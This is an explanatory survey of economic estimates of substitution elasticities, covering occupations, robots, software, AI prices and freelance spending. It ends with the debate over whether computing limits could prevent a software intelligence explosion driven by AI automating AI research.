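Direct estimates usually treat each occupation as a task, because governments collect data on occupations but not on tasks. In 2014 Goos, Manning and Salomons, in *Explaining Job Polarization*, studied 16 Western European countries from 1993 to 2010. They divided workers into 21 occupations, such as office clerks, drivers and health professionals, and estimated how many hours of each occupation an industry uses:

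log(hours) = −[(1 − κ)·within + κ·cross]·log(wage) + cross·log(industry's unit cost) + log(output) + other terms

"Within" and "cross" are the within-task and cross-task elasticities, and κ is labour's share of a task's cost. When an occupation's wage rises, firms replace some of its workers with other inputs and use less of its task. When the industry's costs rise but the occupation's wage does not, the occupation's task becomes relatively cheap and firms use more of it. The response to industry costs identifies the cross-task elasticity, and the response to wages then gives the within-task elasticity.

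The estimated elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.66, with a standard error of 0.14. When an occupation's wage rises by 1%, hours worked in that occupation fall by 0.72%. If labour accounts for 54% of the cost of a task, the average in the data, the within-task elasticity is 0.79.

This ranking of the two elasticities is sensitive to a small change in method. Goos and colleagues also estimate the equation under the assumption that hours rise in proportion to output. The response to wages is then 0.63 and the cross-task elasticity is 0.67, which implies a within-task elasticity of about 0.59. The within-task elasticity is now the smaller of the two, so the condition required for the upper-bound argument fails.

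The cross-task estimate also varies. In regressions that leave out wages, it is about 0.90 with a standard error of 0.16, so these results can't rule out a value of one.

The equation seems to miss part of what happened to employment in routine jobs. Other things equal, hours fell by about 1.1% more a year in an occupation one standard deviation more routine than another. In this model, cheaper machines cause such a fall only if the within-task elasticity exceeds the cross-task elasticity. If these elasticities are 0.79 and 0.66, the price of machines and other inputs would have to fall about 18% a year faster in the more routine occupation to explain the difference in hours. So large a gap is hard to believe for all the inputs an occupation uses. More likely, firms handed whole tasks over to machines, which the equation does not represent because its weights are fixed.

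### Danish factories and the origin of 0.5

Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, uses Danish records from 1995 to 2015 that link individual workers to their employers and to the robots those firms bought. He separates production workers, tech workers (engineers, researchers and skilled technicians) and other workers, and treats each group's work as a task. For any two groups in a firm,

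log(relative employment) = −σ·log(relative wage) + log(relative productivity)

where σ is the cross-task elasticity.

σ is difficult to estimate because productivity may affect wages. If a firm finds better ways to use engineers, it will hire more of them and may have to pay them more. High wages would then go together with high employment, and σ would appear too low. Humlum therefore predicts each year's relative wages from the previous year's wages and hiring. He assumes that last year's decisions don't depend on this year's unexpected changes in productivity.

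His estimate is 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.67. He originally estimated the elasticity on firms without robots, so it should not reflect robots taking over work, but it may reflect tasks moving between groups of workers. If technicians take on some of the assemblers' tasks when assemblers become more expensive, the true elasticity between tasks is below 0.49.

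The firms that bought robots show why this separation matters. Compared with similar firms, their sales rose by about 20%, their spending on production workers fell by about 20%, and their spending on tech workers rose by about 30%. Humlum found that both groups paid about the same wages before adoption, so the shift came from a new method of production. An economist who treated it as a response to wages would get the wrong elasticity.

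| Study | Tasks | Cross-task elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goos and colleagues, with wages | 21 European occupations | 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.93 |
| Goos and colleagues, without wages | 21 European occupations | 0.90 | 0.58 to 1.21 |
| Humlum | Three groups of Danish workers | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 |

*The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.*

Much of the research on automation uses a cross-task elasticity of 0.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo used it in their 2022 study of automation and American wage inequality, and Acemoglu used it again in his 2024 estimate of AI's economic effects. Neither study estimates the value from its own data. In a third paper, Acemoglu and colleagues also use 0.5, citing only Humlum's study of Danish manufacturing. These three uses are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence for the value.

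Acemoglu and colleagues' model also has a capital–labour elasticity of 0.6, the sum of a cross-task elasticity of 0.5 and an extra 0.1 from moving tasks between people and machines. They chose the 0.1 to make the total match Oberfield and Raval's estimate, so the match is not a separate check on the 0.5. A cross-task elasticity of 0.3 with an extra 0.3 would match the estimate equally well.

The choice of 0.5 for the cross-task elasticity has a large effect on their results. They calculate that automation raised American output by 20% between 1980 and 2016, and that this extra output by itself raised wages by 40%, because the formula divides output growth by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same output growth would raise wages by 67%, and the direct wage losses of workers whose tasks were automated would also be two-thirds larger.

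A value of 0.5 is still reasonable given the direct evidence, since it lies within the intervals around both the Danish estimate and the lower European estimate. But the uncertainty is large for predicting growth. If infinitely productive machines did 95% of tasks, output could rise by a factor of about 4 to about 400 within the Danish interval alone. The value of 0.3 is just outside that interval, so the case for it depends mostly on the upper-bound argument and on the chance that occupational data overstate the cross-task elasticity.

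### Machines within an occupation

Economists have also estimated how easily machines replace people within individual occupations. Adachi (2024), in *Robots and Wage Polarization*, combines the prices of imported robots with data on the tasks in each occupation. He estimates that when robots become 10% cheaper to use, wages in American production and transport occupations fall by 1.2%. He also estimates that robots replace workers in production occupations more easily than capital goods in general do.

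In 2023 Julieta Caunedo, David Jaume and Elisa Keller estimated separate capital–labour elasticities for occupations in the United States and found that the elasticities vary widely. An average within-task elasticity, like the 0.79 for Europe, is therefore a poor estimate for some occupations.

These results are all consistent with the assumption of perfect substitution within a narrow task. A delivery driver also loads the van, finds the right door and deals with complaints. A self-driving van might replace the driver completely at driving and not at all at the other three tasks. The elasticity between vans and drivers would then depend on how well more driving makes up for less loading, again mixing within-task and cross-task substitution. A cross-task elasticity between occupations also need not hold between the tasks of one job. Loading and driving are probably much stronger complements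 than the work of clerks and drivers in general.

### Remote work during the pandemic

Matthew Barnett's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI estimated the effect of automating all remote work, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks. Barnett fitted a CES function to American data since 2008 on output and the amounts of remote and in-person work. The best fit was an elasticity of about 12. His results cover a wide range because he used 10 as an optimistic value and 0.5 as a pessimistic one.

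Most of the variation in these data comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of the workforce moved online. Remote work rose sharply, in-person work fell, and output held up fairly well. An accountant who took her laptop home was still doing the same task, but in a CES function these changes look as if remote tasks easily replaced in-person ones. The episode is therefore evidence of how well people can do certain tasks from home, which is closer to a within-task elasticity, and not of whether more accounting can make up for less bricklaying.

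A published reply to Barnett similarly objects that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to do from home, so they provide little evidence about the tasks that did not move. Barnett's estimate also does not account for the American government's heavy spending to support the economy. Both problems make the elasticity look too high.

The pessimistic value also has weak support. It comes from a paper on inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed an elasticity of 0.34 to 0.6 between food and other goods. That is a rough assumption about consumers, and the reply argues that the true value for production could be much lower.

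The reply also shows that an elasticity of 10 could be correct today and still be misleading. It describes an economy with two industries, accounting and bricklaying, that each use remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions. Customers switch between the two industries very easily, so the economy-wide elasticity between remote and in-person work starts at about 10. As remote work becomes more plentiful, customers buy more accounting and less bricklaying. But accounting also needs some in-person work, so once nearly all in-person workers are in accounting, more remote work adds almost nothing, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting value.

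The numbers in this example are extreme, and in another version output still rises 50-fold, so the example shows only that a bottleneck can appear after an easy start. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Is Software Eating the World?* that even an accurate elasticity is not enough to determine the gain in output, which also depends on whether AI does the tasks that limit production.

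### How easily workers change occupation

Another elasticity describes how many workers move between occupations when relative wages change. Fan (2025) studies this movement, which depends on workers' skills, age and retraining costs, while the cross-task elasticity depends on how firms make their products. Assemblers might easily retrain as technicians even if a factory needs assembly and technical work in fixed proportions.

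Researchers using occupational data can easily confuse workers' choices between occupations with firms' choices between them, because wages and employment depend on both. If higher pay for technicians attracts more people into the job, employment and wages rise together, even though firms are no more willing to use technicians in place of assemblers.

Humlum models both sides of the labor market and estimates that robots lowered the real wages of production workers in Danish manufacturing by 5.4% and raised those of tech workers by 3.3%. If workers had been unable to change occupation, the production workers' loss would have been eight times as large. Older production workers lost the most because younger ones had more time to benefit from moving into tech jobs.

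## Estimates for computers, software and AI services

Computers have been getting cheaper for longer than almost any other input, so their share of income should indicate whether the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is above or below one. The data conflict, partly because firms keep finding new uses for computers and partly because national accounts record rented computing poorly.

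### Computers' share of income

Jones and Tonetti plot the share of American private business income that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same decades, and a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Firms use far more computing than in 2000 but pay a smaller share of income for it, as expected if the elasticity of substitution is below one.

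The fall in computing's share from 4.3% to 3.0% supports a low elasticity by its direction more than by its size. Suppose computing became ten times cheaper relative to other inputs after 2000 and firms used it only for the same tasks. With σ = 0.3, its share would have fallen to 0.9%. The actual fall implies a σ of about 0.84, or 0.92 if computing became a hundred times cheaper. σ could still be 0.3 if firms kept giving computers new tasks, which raises the share.

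*On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (Eden and Gaggl, 2016) finds that the income share of information and communication technology has grown sevenfold in the United States since the 1950s, while the share of other capital has had no trend. Computers also got cheaper for most of this longer period, so an economist who ignored new uses would find σ above one for the whole period and below one after 2000. The share probably rose over the longer period because firms found many uses for computers, which had few in the 1950s.

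Other changes could have lowered the share after 2000 even if σ were one. Investment boomed in the late 1990s, so the peak may have been unusually high. Consumers have also moved their spending towards services such as healthcare, and if those industries use fewer computers than average, the national share falls even if no firm changes its methods. Much of this income also depends on constructed rental prices.

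### Software's share since 2017

In a preliminary draft from April 2026, Bontadini and colleagues find that software's share of income in the United States rose sharply from 2017. Their measure includes software products, research on software and AI, and the computing, data and energy that this research uses.

Most of the increase came from software-producing industries, which make up only about 6% of the American business economy outside farming. In other industries the share of digital capital rose modestly, partly because manufacturers and research companies did more of their own software research. The increase is therefore weak evidence that software is replacing labour across the economy. Software companies were investing heavily and using their own tools to write more software, and their measured capital income may include profits from market power.

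Software has still contributed a lot to growth. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes half of the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024 to software products and software research. Productivity grew by an average of 2% a year, so software's share amounts to about 7% of output per hour over seven years. By contrast, under the formula for infinite automation, with σ = 0.3 and a cost share of 2%, infinitely good software would add less than 1% to output. The two results are compatible because the formula covers only tasks that software already does, while the growth estimate also includes new uses and the production of software itself. Anyone who had used the formula in 2017 to set an upper limit on software's total contribution would therefore have greatly underestimated it.

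### Computing that firms rent

When a retailer buys a server, national accountants treat the server as capital and its earnings as part of the retailer's income. When the retailer rents the same computing from a cloud company, they treat the fee as a running cost, like electricity. Take a retailer whose value added (its sales minus the inputs it buys) is $100 million, of which its computers earn $5 million. If it moves all its computing to the cloud for a fee of $5 million, its measured value added falls to $95 million and its computers' share of income falls from 5% to zero. The cloud company's value added rises by $5 million.

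These two errors roughly cancel in national totals, so cloud computing doesn't easily explain why computers' share of all American business income fell. It distorts estimates for individual industries more. As computing gets cheaper, firms switch from owning computers to renting them, and their recorded computer share shrinks as if they had found little use for the cheaper input. This biases the estimated elasticity downwards.

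Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back to the income of digital capital outside the software industries, which noticeably raises digital capital's share of income. They can't separate AI services from ordinary storage and computing, so the adjustment doesn't measure how far AI has spread. New international accounting rules from 2025 solve part of the problem by treating software licences of a year or more as the user's capital, even if the software runs in the cloud. The rules don't treat pay-per-use access to AI models, the main way firms buy AI, as the user's capital.

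### Elasticities from twelve countries

Bontadini and colleagues also estimate elasticities for nine broad industries in the United States and eleven European countries. They average annual data within two periods, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, to reduce the effect of short-run adjustment. They exclude mining, energy and construction, as well as information and communication, where software's role may be unusual.

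Their equation relates changes in each input's share of costs to changes in prices:

change in cost share of input i = β_i + Σ_j γ_ij·(change in log price of j relative to wages)

The constant β_i captures technological change that favours or disfavours input i regardless of prices. With two inputs, the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 + γ_ij/(s_i·s_j), where s_i and s_j are their cost shares and γ_ij is the coefficient linking one input's share to the other's price. Bontadini and colleagues estimate this elasticity for three pairs of inputs. Information capital here means computers, communications equipment and software.

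| Input | Compared with | σ |
|---|---|---|
| All capital | Labour | 0.54 |
| Information capital | Labour and all other capital | 0.82 |
| Software | Labour and all other capital | 0.39 |

The first estimate agrees well with the wider literature on capital and labour. The software estimate is much more fragile because software makes up only about 2.2% of costs, according to the published elasticities. If software becomes 10% cheaper, σ = 0.39 implies that its share falls to about 2.1%, while σ = 1.6 implies that it rises to about 2.3%. Distinguishing complements from substitutes therefore requires detecting a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in a share that cloud accounting distorts. The draft's tables give no standard errors for the elasticities, so it's unclear whether 0.39 and 0.82 really differ.

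Price statistics probably miss some of the improvement in software. Correcting for this would move the estimated elasticity towards one, but not above it. If true price changes were three times as large as the measured ones, the software elasticity would be 0.80 instead of 0.39.

### More than two inputs: the Morishima elasticity

None of these figures measures the elasticity between software and labour alone, because the comparison group also includes buildings and machinery. If economists separate the inputs, they have to decide which adjustments to include, since a firm may change its use of labour, machinery and research all at once when computing gets cheaper.

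The traditional measure is the Allen elasticity, which divides the response of one input's use to a second input's price by the second input's cost share. With two inputs, it equals σ. With three or more, economists can no longer determine which input gains income share by checking whether the elasticity is above or below one.

The Morishima elasticity does. For inputs i and j, it measures what happens when the price of j rises by 1% while output and all other prices stay the same:

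M_ij = (% change in use of i) − (% change in use of j)

If M_ij is below one, a fall in the price of j lowers spending on j relative to spending on i. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in the price of information capital leads firms to use 5.8% more of it and 0.2% less labour. The ratio of information capital to labour rises by 6%, so the elasticity is about 0.6, and spending on information capital falls by about 4% relative to wages.

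The elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour depends on which price changes, because firms adjust their other inputs differently when wages change than when the price of information capital changes. A 10% rise in wages leads firms to use 2.4% more information capital and 1.5% less labour, which gives an elasticity of only 0.39.

| Information capital and... | Allen elasticity | Morishima, price of information capital changes | Morishima, price of the other input changes |
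|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Other physical capital | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Other intangible capital | 1.74 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The Allen elasticity between information capital and other intangible capital, which includes research, design and the organisation of a firm, is 1.74. When these other intangibles become 10% more expensive, firms use only 2% more information capital. The Allen elasticity is high because it is this small response divided by the other intangibles' share of costs, which is about 12%. The Morishima elasticity is below one for every pair of inputs in the study.

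Bontadini and colleagues use their estimates to project cost shares over 40 years. If information capital becomes 10% cheaper each year, its share reaches zero within 30 years and labour's share rises. Information capital's share falls because the estimated elasticities are low, but it reaches zero because the equation subtracts a similar number of percentage points every year. In a CES function the share would shrink without reaching zero. The published figures also imply that once the share is below about 1.6%, firms respond to cheaper computing by using less of it, which makes no sense. The price changes in the underlying data are also much smaller, with information capital becoming only 0.6% cheaper a year from 2011 to 2019.

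### Software and labour in Korea

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) find that software is a substitute for labour, with an estimated elasticity of 1.6 in Korean firms, compared with 0.6 between equipment and labour. If both estimates are right, studies that combine all capital miss this difference because equipment makes up much more of capital than software does. Aum and Shin can estimate the two separately because Korean firms record software as a separate asset.

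Aum and Shin explain the method in a 2022 draft, which has slightly different estimates (0.5 for equipment and 1.7 for software). They extend Oberfield and Raval's use of local wage differences to three inputs, using data from a 2015 census of manufacturers and assuming that software costs the same in every Korean district. Among manufacturers in high-wage districts, software income is higher relative to wages and equipment income is slightly lower. A software elasticity above one and an equipment elasticity below one would produce this pattern.

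High wages might also be a result of advanced technology, so Aum and Shin predict wages from the nationwide growth of the service industries that each district started with. The software elasticity ranges from 1.1 to 2.5 and the equipment elasticity from 0.3 to 0.7 across several versions of this method and a simple regression without it. The main version assumes that software replaces a bundle of labour and equipment. When Aum and Shin bundle software with labour instead, the software elasticity is 1.16 with a standard error of 0.20, so the true value could be slightly below one.

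Research and business support services account for 93% of the weight in the wage predictions, which could make the estimate too high. Districts where these services grew quickly may also have more programmers and consultants, so manufacturers there might use more software whatever they paid their workers. Aum and Shin see the heavy weight on these services as an advantage because their workers could also take jobs in manufacturing.

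These results and those of Bontadini and colleagues can both be correct. The Korean estimate comes from differences in wages, and the twelve-country estimate mainly from changes in the relative price of software. In a firm that uses several inputs, a change in wages and a change in software prices can have different effects. The Korean study has the advantage of not needing to measure changes in software prices, but it covers only manufacturers in one year. Jerbashian's European study of information technology and intellectual property provides some support for its result. It remains unclear whether software by itself is a complement to labour or a substitute for it.

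An elasticity above one would matter a great deal for wages. Aum and Shin calculate that software caused two-thirds of the fall in labour's share of Korean income between 1990 and 2018. They attribute this effect equally to software replacing labour and to higher mark-ups, so much of the change in income shares did not come from substitution.

Averages over all workers may hide opposite effects on different groups. Haskel (2026), in *Our AI work*, says only that past information technology was not very substitutable for labour as a whole. Eden documents a shift of American labour income from routine occupations, which computers replace relatively easily, to non-routine occupations, which computers complement. The groups at risk can also change. Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, find that recent digital technologies in Korea mainly reduced the employment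 of highly skilled workers and women, especially in services outside information technology. Earlier computers and robots had mostly affected less skilled men in manufacturing.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

None of the elasticities so far comes from data on modern AI. Estimating an elasticity from such data requires a price for AI that accounts for its improvement, and official statistics don't yet include that price.

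Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental price index from the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. For each model, the index averages the prices of input and output tokens and divides by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. Token prices fell by 24.5% a year, and capability-adjusted prices by 38.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the capability-adjusted decline is wide, from 14% to 56%, because launches alternated between cheap and expensive models.

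The capability adjustment is partly arbitrary because Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero. GPT-5 has a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, but that 15% gain doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is in any economic sense. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking would stay the same, but the gain would become 67% and the adjusted price would fall much faster. Newer models also often use more tokens per task, so the cost of completing a task may fall more slowly than the price per token.

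Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, find that the price of AI chips, adjusted for speed, memory and power use, fell 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. Over the last six of those years, the American stock of AI capital, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion to $625 billion.

They then estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and equipment in the whole American economy. It is 0.89, which makes them weak complements. This estimate shouldn't be used in the formula for infinite automation, because it measures substitution between inputs rather than tasks and comes from a period when AI was a tiny part of the capital stock.

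Their simulations also estimate the effects of cheaper AI and wider use of AI separately. Halving AI's price raises output by about 1%. Doubling its weight in production without changing its price lowers output by about 1.9%, because firms then rely more on an input they have little of.

### Spending on AI and freelancers

Some firms have already shifted spending from freelancers to AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works, to follow firms that hired through online freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

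To connect the two trends, Stevens compares firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The heaviest users made the largest cuts in freelance spending and the largest increases in AI spending. For each dollar they cut from freelance work, they spent only $0.03 more on AI, while firms in the next group spent $0.30 more.

These ratios are not elasticities, because Stevens doesn't observe how much work the AI did or its price per unit. But they give weak evidence about both kinds of substitution in the task model. If AI took over the freelancers' work, spending moved towards AI as it became cheaper, which suggests a within-task elasticity above one. Total spending on that work fell by 70 to 97 cents for each dollar cut from spending on freelancers, which suggests a cross-task elasticity below one.

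But the firms may not have replaced the work with AI at all. Some may have finished their projects, and others may have given the work to employees, whose wages are not part of the comparison. Stevens also classifies firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter of 2022. Firms with unusually high spending in that quarter would probably have cut back later even without ChatGPT, which would make the amount of AI needed to replace a dollar of freelance work look too small. The comparison also omits spending on AI from Google or Microsoft and on the engineers who install it, which makes that amount look smaller still.

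### An elasticity that falls as AI spreads

The elasticity between AI and labour may also change as firms adopt AI. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. A firm pays a fixed cost to train or adapt a system for a task, then a small running cost for each use, so large firms adopt first.

For example, an AI system might cost $100,000 a year to maintain plus one cent per image, while a worker costs 11 cents per image. The system is then cheaper for firms that inspect more than a million images a year. If cheaper computing halves both of the system's costs, the threshold drops to about 480,000 images. Every firm between the two thresholds switches from workers to AI, so a modest fall in price causes a lot of substitution. Once nearly all the firms and tasks that could switch have done so, cheaper computing mostly lowers the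 cost of work that is already automated.

In the model of Lashkari and colleagues, the elasticity between labour and AI therefore starts above one and later falls below it, and labour's income share first declines and then recovers. They project that by 2035 computer vision will have reached 23% of American firms, which employ 60% of workers. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, they project that real output will be about 7% higher by 2075 and that real wages will rise throughout. An economist who estimated the elasticity in the early years would find strong substitution and could wrongly expect labour's share to keep falling.

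These projections rely on experiments with computer-vision models and on a language model's ratings of each task's complexity and acceptable error rate. The last few percentage points of accuracy cost the most to achieve. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms often save the most money by using AI for part of a task and keeping people for the rest. If each firm has to develop its own system, automation is cost-effective for only about 11% of the wages paid for vision tasks.

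That share rises sharply when many firms use the same AI service and split its development cost. General-purpose language models already work this way, since customers can use them for many tasks without training their own. Small firms could then adopt AI at almost the same time as large ones, which would make the period of strong substitution shorter and more intense than it has been for computer vision.

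## Estimates for computing power and researchers in AI development

Researchers at AI companies think of changes to a model's design, data or training, and test them in experiments that run on expensive chips. If AI systems learned to do the researchers' work, a company could have far more research labour but no more chips. The elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power would then determine whether progress kept accelerating or stalled. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI algorithms ever faster without extra hardware.

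### Unlimited research labour with a fixed number of chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the quality of a company's algorithms, A, as improving at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour, and F is a CES function with elasticity σ. The exponent φ measures whether past progress makes new improvements easier or harder to find. λ (at most one) allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, and θ is a constant. AI systems that can fully replace researchers count towards L, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, so A feeds back into L while K stays fixed.

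Algorithms then improve explosively under these conditions, where γ is the weight on computing power:

- If σ is above one, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ equals one, φ + (1 − γ)·λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is below one, φ alone must exceed 1.

For example, with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, an explosion occurs only if σ is above 1. The last condition is very demanding, because if φ exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

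An elasticity below one could still allow a large temporary acceleration. The formula for infinitely productive machines implies that, if research labour accounts for half of research costs, an unlimited supply of it would double research effort at σ = 0.5 and raise it eightfold at σ = 0.75.

### Two opposite estimates from 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of four companies: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They take staff numbers from PitchBook, a company database, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips, adjusted for speed. The best wage data come from the accounts of DeepMind and, for its early years, OpenAI. Whitfill and Wu fill the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

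Their first equation is the basic regression for capital and labour, without a term for technology:

log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/r)

H is the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of computing power. The constant can differ between companies. The estimated σ is 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are strong substitutes.

The second equation allows for the growing size of AI models. An experiment on a small model may not show whether an idea works on the largest ones, so Whitfill and Wu replace computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its newest models. This is research computing divided by training computing. The equation becomes

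log(K/H) = constant + σ·log(w/r) + (1 − σ)·log(training computing)

The estimate is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers appear to be almost perfect complements.

The answer reverses because computing power became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold relative to wages, and a company employs ten times as many people and uses a thousand times as much computing for both research and training.

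| | Measured in computing power | Measured in frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls to 1/10 | rises 100-fold |
| Quantity per employee | rises 100-fold | falls to 1/10 |
| Spending relative to wages | rises 10-fold | rises 10-fold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

Spending rises by the same amount in both columns. The thing being bought has become cheaper in the first column, so σ is above one, and more expensive in the second, so σ is below one.

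A further weakness of the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu have no separate figures for research computing. A news report put OpenAI's spending on it at a third of its spending on training in 2024, and they apply this ratio to every company and year. The number of possible frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Training computing is also on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, the regression tests whether companies with a given amount of training computing employed fewer people when wages were high relative to computing prices. They did not, so the estimate of σ is close to zero. But the staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and young companies hire for many reasons besides computing prices.

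Other versions of the regressions give these results, with standard errors in brackets:

| Version | Observations | σ, computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different computing prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Wages predicted from local pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

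Calculating computing prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to just below one, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The dates they list give only 25 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the years are not independent because staff, models and computing all grew together. The regressions also face the usual identification problem, because research may have come to need more computing per person regardless of prices.

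Both researchers later contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a survey that calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". That assessment is fair, and the survey lists no newer estimate of this elasticity.

### How tightly computing power limits research

Researchers at Forethought expect limited computing power to slow a software intelligence explosion, but not necessarily prevent it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, but finds plausible workarounds. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses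 more than ten years into the same time.

One possible workaround is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how an idea will perform on a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this removes the bottleneck only if that factor of a thousand keeps growing, which would require AI systems to become better than people at such predictions and keep improving.

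Better algorithms may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs double, so research effort doubles at any σ. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1, even if the inputs are complements. But if companies use the gains to train larger models and have to test ideas at the new scale, the number of experiments doesn't rise. A company could avoid this by keeping its largest model the same size for a while, if improvements found at that size were still useful.

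Some evidence suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Small tests would then miss part of an idea's value. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. This shows that experiments are important to the company, but not how easily it could replace them. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three, unless the two sources define research differently. An incorrect ratio would bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates only if it changed over the decade.

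Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much a small improvement in AI speeds up research today, which doesn't require knowing the elasticity of substitution (σ). They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that the current increase is 9% per point, and that this figure is rising. What happened after an acceleration began would depend on σ. If σ is below one, the acceleration could fade as research labour became plentiful.

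### Better research judgement

AI could also save computing power by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The paper compares the models with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts working under the same limits.

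If a model needs 20 hours to match a result that took an expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

This is good evidence that better judgement can replace some computing on tasks of this kind. We can't infer σ from it, because judgement could enter the production function in two ways. If a better researcher is equivalent to more researchers, the amount of computing saved has a limit when σ is below one. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, even unlimited labour could replace at most half the computing, so the multiplier couldn't exceed 2. If better judgement instead makes every hour of computing more productive, the multiplier can grow without limit at any σ. Jaffe and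 Sherburn define judgement in the second way, as a multiplier on computing power. Opus 5.5's confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2, so the first way remains possible.

Estimating σ would require varying research labour and computing separately. One test comes close by having Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and total cost by 53%. The interval for the efficiency factor, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Even a precise result would give only one rate of exchange between thinking and computing, while σ depends on how that rate changes as thinking becomes more plentiful.

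The mix of inputs was also unlike that of a large AI company. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including about $100 for the chip. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Computing might be much easier to cut back on when it is such a small share of the total cost than when it is most of it.

A second measure in *TasteVal* compares final scores after the full 40 hours, which bears more directly on what research labour can achieve with fixed hardware. Leading models' scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have become much faster at reaching results that people can reach, while their lead in final results has grown more slowly. However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the scores have no fixed relationship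 to the value of a discovery.

The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Each task has a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 official submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models also didn't choose which problems to work on. A benchmark from Anthropic tests part of that skill by asking models to choose between research proposals. Models are scored against the preferences of experienced researchers, with whom other researchers agree about 77% of the time, so the results can't be used to estimate how much computing power a better choice would save.

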